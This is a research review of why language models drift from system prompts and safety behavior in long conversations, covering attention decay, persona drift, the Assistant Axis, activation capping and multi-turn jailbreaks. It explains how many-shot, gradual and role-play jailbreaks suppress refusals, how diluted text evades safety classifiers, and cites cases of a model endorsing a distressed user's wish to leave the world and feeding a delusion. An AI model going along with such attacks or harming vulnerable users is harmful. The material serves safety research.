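The explanation comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and paired each with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. Two copies of the same chatbot, with different system prompts, then talked to each other for eight rounds. Afterwards, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with the probe question and let the tested chatbot answer again. This let them check its behavior throughout the conversation without disturbing it.

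On average, across 200 random pairs of system prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5's adherence to its prompt fell less, by about 10%. LLaMA2-chat-70B also drifted from its prompt when its conversation partner had no system prompt.

To see whether attention was involved, Li and colleagues tracked π(t), the system prompt's share of attention, in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, and published the results for one attention head over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the model had attended equally to every token, the share would have declined smoothly, whoever was writing. Training on human feedback raised the share but did not stop it from falling. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements show only that instruction drift and attention decay occur together.

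They explain the steps with a geometric argument. A model represents each token as a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose the arrows for the system prompt point in similar directions, so they fit inside a narrow cone. A head's output is a weighted sum of earlier arrows, and because the weights are positive, the sum can't point outside the cone. If the rest of the network also keeps arrows inside the cone, everything the model writes by itself will stay close to the prompt. The partner's messages can point anywhere, so each one widens the cone, and the prompt's original directions make up a smaller part of it.

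The argument shows why a partner's text might matter more than the model's own, but it describes only which directions the text covers and doesn't give a value for π(t). It also leaves out large parts of a real network. Li and colleagues prove that random user tokens will almost certainly spread the cone over the whole space once the number of tokens is slightly more than four times the number of dimensions. The 70B model has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times the model's context window.

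These models date from 2023, but newer ones still lose track of their instructions. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether models follow constraints such as style, language and format over 50 turns, and found that compliance fell steadily even with a single constraint set in the first turn. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that compliance in that test fell by more than 11% with one constraint and more than 38% with several at once. *DIAL* (2026) tested a model that had learned to follow a one-line description of a desired attribute. When the line appeared only in the first turn, the model lost the attribute from the second turn on, and training on longer conversations did not fix this.

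### Giving the prompt more attention

Li and colleagues also tried to stop the drift by changing the attention weights. Their method, split-softmax, replaces the prompt's share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so the total stays one. Small shares grow by a larger factor than big ones, so the method also slows the decline. With k = 0.5 and uniform attention, the share of a 200-token prompt would fall from 45% at 1,000 tokens to 14% at 10,000, instead of from 20% to 2%.

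The researchers compared split-softmax with two alternatives on LLaMA2-chat-70B, using 20 pairings of five system prompts. One repeats the system prompt before some of the partner's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods kept the model closer to its instructions, but the more strongly the researchers applied each one, the lower the model scored on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general ability.

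Split-softmax worked at least as well as the alternatives for a given drop in exam score. It could match the effect of repetition without taking up context space, and exceed it if a larger drop was acceptable. Guidance worked very well in the first round but much less well in later ones.

When both methods lowered exam scores by about the same amount, split-softmax worked better than repetition early in the conversation, and repetition worked better late. This counts somewhat against the attention-decay explanation, because an attention-based fix should help most late, when the prompt has lost the most attention. The result isn't decisive, since split-softmax offsets only part of the decline. The experiment is also limited as a test of cause, because split-softmax raises the prompt's share of attention from the first reply, before the prompt has lost any. It shows that extra attention makes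 a model follow its instructions more closely, which could be true even if something else caused the drift.

Another of the study's findings points to such a cause. The researchers also asked the tested chatbot the question designed to probe its partner's instructions. Over the rounds, it increasingly behaved as its partner's system prompt required, though it had never seen that prompt. A chatbot that had merely lost its instruction to speak French should return to its ordinary English. If it becomes unusually cheerful because its partner has been told to be joyful, it must have picked this up from the partner's messages, by copying their style or inferring something about the speakers. Attention decay may have made this easier by weakening the chatbot's own instruction.

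### Later interventions

Later methods confirm that increasing attention to instructions helps models follow them. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) describes a method that increases the share of the model's attention on user-marked passages as it writes. This improved instruction following in models of several sizes. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler method that adds a constant to the attention scores of all instruction tokens. It matched or beat the alternatives across 15 tasks, although too large a constant can make a model give too little weight to context it needs.

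The same paper treats instruction following as a competition between the rules in the instructions and the rules a model picks up from the rest of the context. More attention to the instructions makes it harder for the rest of the context to override them. If this is right, attention decay and pattern imitation work together in a many-shot jailbreak, because the length of the prompt weakens the influence of the instructions while the demonstrations supply a competing rule.

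Xiang's experiments come closer to testing causation. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by identical text and measured how far apart the activations were. Any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained models.

Xiang then added a bonus to the prompt's attention scores. The bonus grew with the length of the text, just fast enough to cancel the dilution that uniform attention would cause. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long passage right after the prompt. The table shows the results for a late layer of Pythia-160m. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less accurately.

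| Intervention | α | Difference left when the text becomes ten times longer | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 22% | none |
| Bonus on the control passage | 0.53 | 30% | 10% |
| Bonus on the prompt | 0.25 | 56% | 16% |

The prompt's trace therefore faded much more slowly when Xiang canceled the dilution, and the control shows that disturbing the model's attention doesn't by itself produce most of this effect. The control bonus probably helped a little because the passage right after the prompt already carries some of the prompt's influence. These results are good evidence that dilution makes a prompt's trace fade in these models. However, the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tests on activations used models without chat training. A trace in the activations also isn't the same as obedience to an instruction.

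Xiang tested obedience separately, with a chat model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) whose system prompt told it to answer only in French. The user wrote in English for eight turns. Without a bonus, 78% of conversations stayed entirely in French. A bonus that grew with the conversation raised this to as much as 91%, but a constant bonus of the same average size reached 88%. Each condition had only 32 conversations, and Xiang treats the differences as trends. If the decline in attention were the problem, the growing bonus should have clearly outperformed the constant one. Xiang concludes that extra attention to the instruction helps whether or not the bonus grows, so this trial has the same weakness as the split-softmax experiment.

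In a preliminary run, the prompt's trace also faded at a similar rate whether a person or the model wrote the text that followed. This fits poorly with the cone argument, which holds that the model's own text does almost no harm, although Li and colleagues measured attention while Xiang measured activations.

### Influence without attention

An instruction can keep influencing a model's output after the model's attention to it has faded. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier that saw only the generated words could no longer tell which details the prompt had contained, but after 512 tokens it could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for one model and 84% for another. A prompt in French makes the first sentence likely to be French, and each French sentence makes the next one more likely to be French too. A system prompt that asks for careful behavior could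 persist in the same way, with each careful reply making the next more likely to be careful. If the model then starts to misbehave, those replies would instead make further misbehavior more likely.

Attention weights are also a poor measure of influence. Trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token or on punctuation, which carry little information about the prompt. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), a small study of messages inserted into a model's context, the message that received the most attention had no effect on behavior, and the only message that did have an effect received less attention.

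*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) offers a different reason why models lose track of earlier text. In its memory tasks, models often failed to recognize an item even though their most relevant heads were attending to it. Sharpening those heads' attention barely helped, while removing interfering content helped more. A long conversation might therefore weaken an instruction's effect by surrounding it with competing material, even if the model still attends to the instruction.

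### Refusals that need no system prompt

The system prompt's fading influence can't explain why a model loses behavior that never depended on the prompt. Refusals come mostly from training, and models such as Claude Opus 5 still fail in some long conversations that have no system prompt.

The same objection applies to many-shot jailbreaks, which overcome refusals that the model would give even without a system prompt. A direct test would run identical many-shot prompts with and without a system prompt. If attention decay were the main cause, adding demonstrations should have little effect when there is no system prompt whose influence could fade.

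This also limits the damage that attention decay can do. At worst, the system prompt loses all its influence and the model behaves as it would in the same conversation without one. Going by Anthropic's results for Opus 5, losing the claude.ai system prompt completely would lower scores by about 21 points in conversations about self-harm and not at all in those about elections.

When a system prompt makes a model less safe than its default, the model's behavior should improve as the prompt's influence fades. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found this in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, played eight fictional characters, among them the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers inserted test questions covering the character's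 personality, general tasks, and safe and unsafe requests, then compared the answers with those of the same model with no character assigned.

As the conversations went on, the characters' measured personality traits moved away from those of the fictional figures and toward those of the model with no assigned character, and their wording became harder to distinguish from that model's. The characters were at first more willing than the unassigned model to answer unsafe requests, but they refused more of them over time. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, stayed in character and answered a question about hurting someone at the beginning, but refused it outright after 102 rounds. Every conversation fit within the model's context window, so the instructions were still available when the models stopped following them.

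This is what attention decay predicts for an assigned persona. It is the opposite of a gradual jailbreak, because the models returned to the default behavior they learned in safety training, which includes refusing harmful requests. Measurements along the Assistant Axis, a direction in the activations that tracks how far a model is acting as the Assistant, suggest that some conversations may pull a model away from that default, but fading instructions alone would not cause this.

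Two details show that length was not the only factor. The characters faded faster when users asked for help with ordinary tasks than when users interviewed them, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. In an interview, the character's answers keep restating who it is, which reinforces the character. The characters also refused more harmless requests as the interviews went on. They had started out refusing more of these than the model did with no character assigned, so they were moving further from its default.

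### Reminders

If a system prompt fades because it is far back in the conversation and surrounded by other text, repeating it should restore its effect. In September 2026, Leins, Haase and colleagues tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* with 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models scored the student's recent behavior on a clinical questionnaire with scores from 0 to 54.

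Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so current models also drift a long way from an assigned persona. The researchers compared three kinds of reminder, each of which the model saw only while writing its next reply:

| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| The full persona description again | 35–38% |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
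| A short instruction about the specific behaviors that had drifted | 87% |

None of them stopped the drift completely. When the researchers repeated the full description between two scorings, the score rose by 0.8 points on average, compared with a fall of 5.2 points when they gave no reminder. The 5.2-point figure includes the early part of the conversation, when scores fell in every condition. Repeating the description therefore halted the decline for a while but recovered little of the earlier loss. The true recovery was probably somewhat larger, because each score covered two of the student's replies and the reminder applied to only one.

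Attention decay predicted a marked recovery after a late repetition of the description, while pattern imitation predicted little. The recovery fell between the two predictions, which suggests that the repeated description only partly overcame the influence of the student's recent replies. The specific instruction's success also counts against a purely attentional account. At two to four sentences, it worked much better than the full description, apparently because it specified which behaviors to correct, information that more attention to the original prompt could not have supplied. However, Leins and colleagues did not measure attention, and they treat the comparison as exploratory because the specific instruction differed from the other reminders in several ways.

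Reminders also worked in *Drift No More?* (2025), where drift leveled off instead of growing without limit. π(t) could still have been falling, since behavior can't drift any further once it reaches the default. The leveling could equally reflect a balance between the instructions and the rest of the conversation. In the trial by Leins and colleagues, the unaided models were still drifting at the last turn.

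### When the harmful text is what gets diluted

Defenders of the attention decay explanation can reply that researchers should measure attention to the words that reveal a request's harm, not attention to the system prompt. A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has to detect the harm, and a long context might dilute those words. This version of the explanation works without a system prompt and doesn't require any change in the weights.

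The most detailed evidence for it comes from safety classifiers, models that classify text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of them, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. They hid short unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. In a second version, they filled the same lengths by repeating only the unsafe passage.

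| Text around the unsafe passage | Unsafe texts detected at 256 words | Unsafe texts detected at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76% | 25% |
| More copies of the unsafe passage | 85% | 68% |

As texts grew longer, detection fell by about 51 points when the unsafe passage made up a shrinking share of the text and by about 18 points when its share stayed the same. Length alone therefore reduces detection, but dilution reduces it more. The classifiers still recognized safe texts about as well as before, so they had not become unreliable in general. The effect of dilution varied widely between classifiers. LlamaGuard3-8B's detection rate fell from 66% to 14.5%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell only from 84% to 69%.

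Chen and colleagues studied six classifiers as the input grew 128 times longer. The share of attention on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, a much smaller drop than uniform attention would produce. The classifiers' preference for the verdict "unsafe" also weakened. Across combinations of model and length, less attention went with a weaker preference and fewer detections, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

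When they removed everything except the unsafe passage, detection rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead kept only the same amount of random filler, detection fell to 24%, so shortening the text did not help by itself. They also multiplied the attention on the passage by up to eight in the 5% of heads that best picked it out, but detection rose by only 6.4 percentage points. Attention in these heads contributes to detection, but increasing it helps much less than removing the filler. The filler may also interfere in other ways, or the loss of attention may be spread over many more heads.

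Classifiers of this kind are language models with extra training, so they compute attention the same way chat models do. Chen and colleagues also found that the heads that detect unsafe passages largely exist before the extra training, which mainly strengthens them. Chat models built on similar base models may well have such heads too. But a classifier has to judge a whole text, and the unsafe passage can be anywhere in it, while a chat model mainly has to answer the latest message. In a typical gradual jailbreak, that message contains the harmful request and comes right before the reply. Dilution should matter more when the final request looks innocent and only an earlier message reveals its purpose.

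Dilution is a particularly poor explanation for many-shot attacks, because nearly all of the prompt's text is harmful. Adding demonstrations strengthens the attack without diluting the harmful content. The six classifiers' average detection rate fell from 93% on the shorter many-shot prompts to 39% on the longest, although there was almost nothing harmless in them. For one classifier, 88% of the outputs were not verdicts because the demonstrations had diverted it from its task, which looks more like pattern imitation than dilution. Dilution is a more plausible explanation for attacks that use harmless or meaningless filler, although filler had much less effect in the tests by Kim, Lee and colleagues when no malicious instruction came before it.

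Studies of models that answer users directly provide some support. According to *Attention Slipping* (2025), attention to the unsafe part of a request falls during successful jailbreaks, and sharpening attention can serve as a defense. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) examined models that read images and call outside tools before they answer. The models refused less often as more tool outputs accumulated between the harmful request and the final answer. Repeating the original request and image reduced failures to refuse by 7.6% on average. The repetition raised the request's share of the context and moved it closer to the answer, so either change could explain the improvement.

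## Measured drift away from the Assistant character

If a model changes character during a conversation, its activations should change as well as its answers. To detect this change, researchers first need to know how the model's activations differ between answering as the Assistant and playing another character.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) measured this difference in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers instructed each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a teacher, a pirate and a ghost. As each character, the model answered 240 questions meant to bring out the character's personality, including one about people who take credit for others' work. The researchers then averaged the activations over all tokens of the answers in which the model fully took on the role, which gave one vector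 per character. They also averaged the activations for the model's ordinary answers to the same questions.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the ordinary answers and the role-played ones:

v = (mean activation over default Assistant answers) − (mean of the character vectors)

The researchers place a new answer on the axis by averaging its activations into a vector h and computing the dot product ⟨h, v⟩, which is the answer's projection. The higher the projection, the more the activations resemble the Assistant's rather than those of the role-played characters.

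Any two sets of answers differ somewhat on average, so a direction found this way might mean little. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked for the direction along which the characters differ most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default Assistant almost at the consultants' end. In the middle layer of each model, the cosine between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71, where 1 would mean identical directions. Resemblance to the Assistant therefore seems to be the main way in which characters differ within these models.

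Something like the axis exists before post-training. The researchers took two models that had only been pretrained, pushed their activations toward the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned therapists and consultants more often, and religious purposes less often. This fits the idea that post-training selects the Assistant from characters the model learned in pretraining. The projection is a single number, so it measures how far the model is from the Assistant but doesn't identify the character it is closer to.

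### Which conversations drifted

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each lasting up to 15 turns. When the user wanted help with coding or writing, the tested models stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, they moved far away from it. All three tested models did this, regardless of which of three other models played the user. The tested models had no system prompt, so fading instructions can't explain the drift.

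The researchers also examined which messages came before a drop in the projection. Requests for technical explanations, practical advice or edits to a text kept the models near the Assistant end. The models moved away from it when users revealed emotional distress, pressed them to reflect on how they work or asked for writing in a particular voice.

To measure the influence of the latest message, the researchers turned 15,000 user messages into vectors representing their meaning. The latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

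The messages predicted the model's position well but its movement poorly, as if the model took up a new position for each message rather than being pushed some distance from its previous one. Pushes of that kind should have made the movement easy to predict from the messages, whereas new positions should produce a low figure for movement. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position, the rest is noise, and the effects of successive messages correlate at 0.5 because conversations stay on one subject. The latest message would then explain only about 12% of the variation in movement.

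This result fits poorly with the idea that evidence about the speaker builds up turn by turn, but the latest message isn't independent of the earlier ones. By the tenth turn of a conversation about loneliness, the user's message reflects what the model has already said, so some of the message's apparent effect comes from the history. The projection also depends on the kind of reply the message needs, since the Assistant writes differently when it comforts someone than when it fixes a bug. To separate the effect of the message from that of the history, researchers would have to keep the final message the same and change only the earlier turns.

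### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether drift makes harmful answers more likely. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests. The further its first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 across the three models.

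Correlations of that size mean the projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the model misbehaved. Much of the rest depends on who the character is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The paper concludes that leaving the Assistant character opens up the possibility of harmful traits, not that it produces them. The role instruction was still in the context when the harmful request arrived, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer.

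### Activation capping

To test whether position on the axis affects behavior, the researchers intervened on it directly. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor τ under the projection and changes the activations h at a given layer only when they fall below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length one. If the floor is 10 and the projection is 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which raises the projection to 10. The researchers set the floor close to the average projection of default Assistant answers and applied it to every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

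The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, each a single prompt that gives the model a persona likely to comply. Without capping, between 65% and 89% of the prompts produced harmful answers, compared with at most 4.5% when the same harmful questions came without a persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% and did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. A 60% cut from those starting rates would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the effect on new jailbreaks might be somewhat smaller.

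They also replayed several long conversations with the same user messages and capping on. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. Without capping, the model's replies moved slowly away from the Assistant end, until it claimed a special bond with the user and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its replies identified the messages as signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people. In another, Qwen came to support a user's delusion about awakening an AI, but its replies stayed measured with capping. These conversations are illustrations rather than a sample, but they resemble a gradual jailbreak more closely than the 1,100 single prompts do.

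### Does capping work through character or through refusal?

Capping shows that the Assistant Axis affects harmful behavior, but not that it does so by keeping the model in character. The axis might overlap with whatever the model uses to refuse, in which case raising the projection would trigger refusals regardless of which character the model is playing.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had already described how to find a direction in chat models' activations that controls refusal. Removing the direction at every layer stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

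The models' replies suggest that the Assistant Axis is different from a tendency to refuse. When Lu and colleagues pushed models toward the Assistant end during the persona jailbreaks, harmful answers became much rarer but refusals rose only slightly. In most cases, the models still responded to the question but steered their answers toward something harmless. Llama, playing an extremist who had advocated vandalism, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. The long conversations support the same interpretation. A user who talks about loneliness hasn't asked for anything a model should refuse, so a stronger tendency to refuse would not by itself improve the replies.

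*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compared the Assistant and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. Moving toward the Assistant therefore causes almost no movement along the refusal direction, and the little it causes is away from refusal. However, these models are much smaller than the ones Lu and colleagues capped, and a change along one direction can still affect the other in later layers, even if the two are perpendicular.

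Zhong and Li also report an interaction of that kind. They found a direction for a compliant persona, and adding it at layer 20 reduced Llama's refusal rate from 97% to 2%. Removing it restored the rate to 97%, whereas removing a random direction had no effect. They conclude that persona controls whether a model expresses its refusal. But the full recovery came from removing the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later restored the rate to 86%, which is a little more informative. Adding the direction also damaged the model, with 56% of its answers incoherent or otherwise degenerate and only 42% actually complying.

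The compliant direction was also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, so a model might become dangerously compliant while its projection onto the axis stays in the normal range. In that case, capping would not take effect.

Better controls would help show what capping does. Pushing a model along any direction that overlaps with the Assistant Axis also moves it along the axis, even if the direction has nothing to do with character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how far random directions with the same overlap move the model, and counting only the excess as a real effect. A similar control for capping would set a minimum for the model's activations along other directions, including the refusal direction, and compare the resulting answers.

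### Long coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions after different conversation histories. They collected 57 long sessions of people working with AI coding agents. At various points, they copied the context, used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so the question could not influence the rest of the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the cautious manner of the default Assistant, which typically disclaims personal preferences. The researchers then asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and defined drift as the difference between the two scores.

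In the broadest comparison, 23 models from 10 organizations received the text of one session of 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. Almost no model showed a difference on simple factual questions, such as the capital of France. Newer models, added in September 2026 and tested with ten sessions, varied just as widely. Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

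This is compatible with the finding that coding conversations keep models near the Assistant end. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the models helped with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. A model can stay in the Assistant character during the work and still talk about itself more freely once the subject changes.

The drift was already present at the first regular checkpoint and declined slightly over the rest of the session. In a closer look at four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 showed drift after one step, Sonnet 4.6 showed it within 25 steps, and Opus 4.1 showed none within 1,500. When a session gets too long, the coding software replaces older text with a summary. Across 169 such summaries, the average drift changed by only 0.03 points, so summarizing neither reset it nor made it reliably worse.

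Attention decay does not easily explain these results. The filler was as long as the real text, so length alone can't account for the difference, and if fading instructions were the cause, the effect should have grown with the session. The results do not clearly favor character inference either. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers about as much as the real history did, so any stretch of real coding work seems to be enough to produce the shift. Models also continued to identify themselves as AI systems. The changes were mostly in their manner and their willingness to state preferences, which Ding and colleagues describe as a change in register, without assuming a hidden persona.

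The size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, tested on all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drift of 0.17 points, but a GPT judge found a change of 0.12 points in the opposite direction. The judges agreed better on which models drift more than others. These results don't measure safety directly, since naming a favorite programming language doesn't show that a model has become more willing to help with a crime.

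The researchers tried to reverse the drift with a short reminder. It stated that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gave an example of a terse, correctly formatted answer. They compared it with placebos that had the same structure but did not mention the model's identity, such as an exchange about converting units.

| Claude Sonnet 5 after a real session | Nothing added | Placebo about unit conversion | Reminder |
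|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the personal questions (0–3) | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.91 |
| Correct output on four unrelated format rules | 82% | 89% | 90% |

The reminder worked no better than the placebo on the format rules. Any short, disciplined exchange seems to make the model follow such rules more closely, whether or not it concerns the Assistant. The reminder did much better than the placebo on the personal questions, but it practically contained the answers. After reading that it has no aesthetic preferences, a model can repeat the claim without having returned to the Assistant character.

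Ding and colleagues also tested the Assistant Axis on Qwen 3 32B. A real session had lowered the model's projection onto the axis compared with a fresh chat, so they added enough of the axis to make up the difference. This restored the projection but not the answers, whose scores fell slightly as more of the axis was added. In this case, the position on the axis looks like a symptom of the drift rather than its cause. But Ding and colleagues intervened at a single middle layer, while Lu and colleagues capped eight later layers of the same model, and the two groups measured different behavior. The finding limits what we can expect capping to repair, but it doesn't refute the results on jailbreaks.

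### Does the model still register the harm?

A model might also comply with a harmful request in an escalating conversation because it no longer recognizes the request as harmful. It could then help while staying fully in the Assistant character.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found evidence for this in five successful escalations against the 2024 model Llama-3-8B and a version of it hardened against jailbreaks. They trained a classifier to tell from the activations whether an answer to a single request was harmful or benign, with over 99% accuracy. Then they took the final harmful answer from each escalation and fed it back to the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The words of the answer were always the same, so any change in the activations had to come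 from the context.

The classifier labeled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful when the model had read more of the conversation. The first earlier exchange usually accounted for most of the drop. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the share labeled harmful rose sharply. They suggest that each step of an escalation lacks an explicitly harmful context, so the model's activations remain in a benign region until it has produced the harmful text.

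In one further test of the model's own earlier replies, the researchers put the entire conversation into a single user message, which removed the markers showing that the assistant had written some of it. The results were nearly identical. In another, they hid the earlier replies from the model while it processed the final answer, and the share of tokens labeled harmful rose in some cases but barely changed in others. Character inference should depend on which lines belong to the assistant, but here the text mattered regardless of who was marked as its author, at least for how the model represented harm.

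Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that their classifier may not capture how the model itself represents harm. It was trained only on single requests, so its output may reflect some other difference between single requests and long conversations.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion, that escalation doesn't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. They studied three small open models and three automated methods of escalation, and measured the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model answers. Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from benign ones as they went on. The distinction was clearest with the full history, and weaker when the researchers removed the history or merged the conversation into one message. The direction in the activations that separated harmful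 from benign conversations was only weakly related to the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they examined different text with different methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the answer with a classifier trained on single requests. Husieva and Alvarez examined the request and got their clearest results from directions derived from multi-turn conversations. Harm in a long conversation may still be detectable but take a different form than in a single request, so that defenses built for single requests miss it.

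The newer study doesn't prove that the model recognizes the harm, either. Husieva and Alvarez note that later messages in an attack tend to be more explicit, which would make them easier to separate. An automated attacker may also write differently from a benign user, and a direction derived from such conversations could reflect that difference in style. Consistent with this, directions from one method of escalation often worked less well on another. The model also may not use the information that a researcher can extract from its activations.

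### Recognizing harm without refusing

If the model does detect the harm and complies anyway, something must go wrong between recognition and refusal. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The activations at the end of a request mainly reflect whether it is harmful, and those at the tokens just after it mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

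Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used this separation to study prompts that wrap a harmful request in a role-play. They paired every harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, and subtracted the average activations for the benign requests from those for the harmful ones. Let r be this difference without the role-play and δ the difference with it. The share of the original difference that survives the role-play is:

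ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A value of 1 means the role-play leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and a value near 0 means almost none of it remains along that direction.

The researchers computed ρ in the later layers of three models. For requests that the models normally refused but answered under the role-play, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the response. When the models refused despite the role-play, ρ at the start of the response was 0.26 to 0.30. The models therefore kept most of the distinction between harmful and benign while they read the request, but much less of it remained when the response began.

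The weak signal at the start of the answer is partly expected, because a model's internal states should differ more when it is about to refuse one request and answer another than when it is about to answer both. The strong signal at the request is more informative because it is evidence against the idea that these role-plays work by disguising the harm.

Editing the activations at the start of the answer confirmed that they influence refusal. When the researchers added back the part of the difference that the role-play had removed, some settings restored refusal for every request. These edits were tested on the same requests they were derived from, but later edits also reduced harmful answers to new requests in many cases. However, the later edits were not selective. One of them raised refusals of benign requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma, so it acted more like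 a general push toward refusing than a repair of the model's ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

In this comparison, the ordinary prompts for two of the three models came with a system message and the role-plays did not, so the missing message may explain part of the change. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemma accepts no system message and showed the same pattern. All of the prompts were also single messages, so the results show that a model can recognize harm and still comply, but not that this is what happens over fifty turns.

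Different jailbreaks probably suppress different signals in the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of single-prompt attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Assigning a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, which agrees with the role-play study. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal but not the refusal signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, the harm signal returned even if it had been missing at the request. Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate the two signals together, which cut the average success rate of attacks to between a quarter and a fifth of its earlier level.

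An escalating conversation could combine these failures. Its early steps resemble rewording, since each request looks harmless on its own, while its later steps might work more like a persona if the model has taken on a role. The change inside the model may also be sudden. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports conversations in which the activations moved from a region associated with refusal to one associated with compliance in a single large step and then stayed there.

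### What imitation alone could produce

Pattern imitation could produce much of the evidence for drift, and could easily produce the results from the coding sessions. Working transcripts are full of direct, committed statements, and a model that continued in that voice would name a favorite programming language rather than deny having one. This would also explain why shuffled and unrelated sessions work equally well, since they have the same voice. The escalations that worked without assistant markers fit too, because a model can copy text whether or not it is marked as the assistant's.

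Imitation alone could move a model along the Assistant Axis. The projection is an average over the tokens of an answer, so it partly reflects how the answer is written. A model that picked up the tone of a distressed user, and then the tone of its own previous replies, would write less and less like a consultant, and its projection would fall whether or not it had inferred a new character.

The persona jailbreaks and role-plays are harder to explain by pattern imitation, because they describe a character without showing any exchanges in which it misbehaves, so the model has no misconduct to copy. These experiments show that character can override refusal. But they assign the role in a single prompt, so they don't show whether gradual jailbreaks, which use a long run of examples or small steps, work through the same mechanism.

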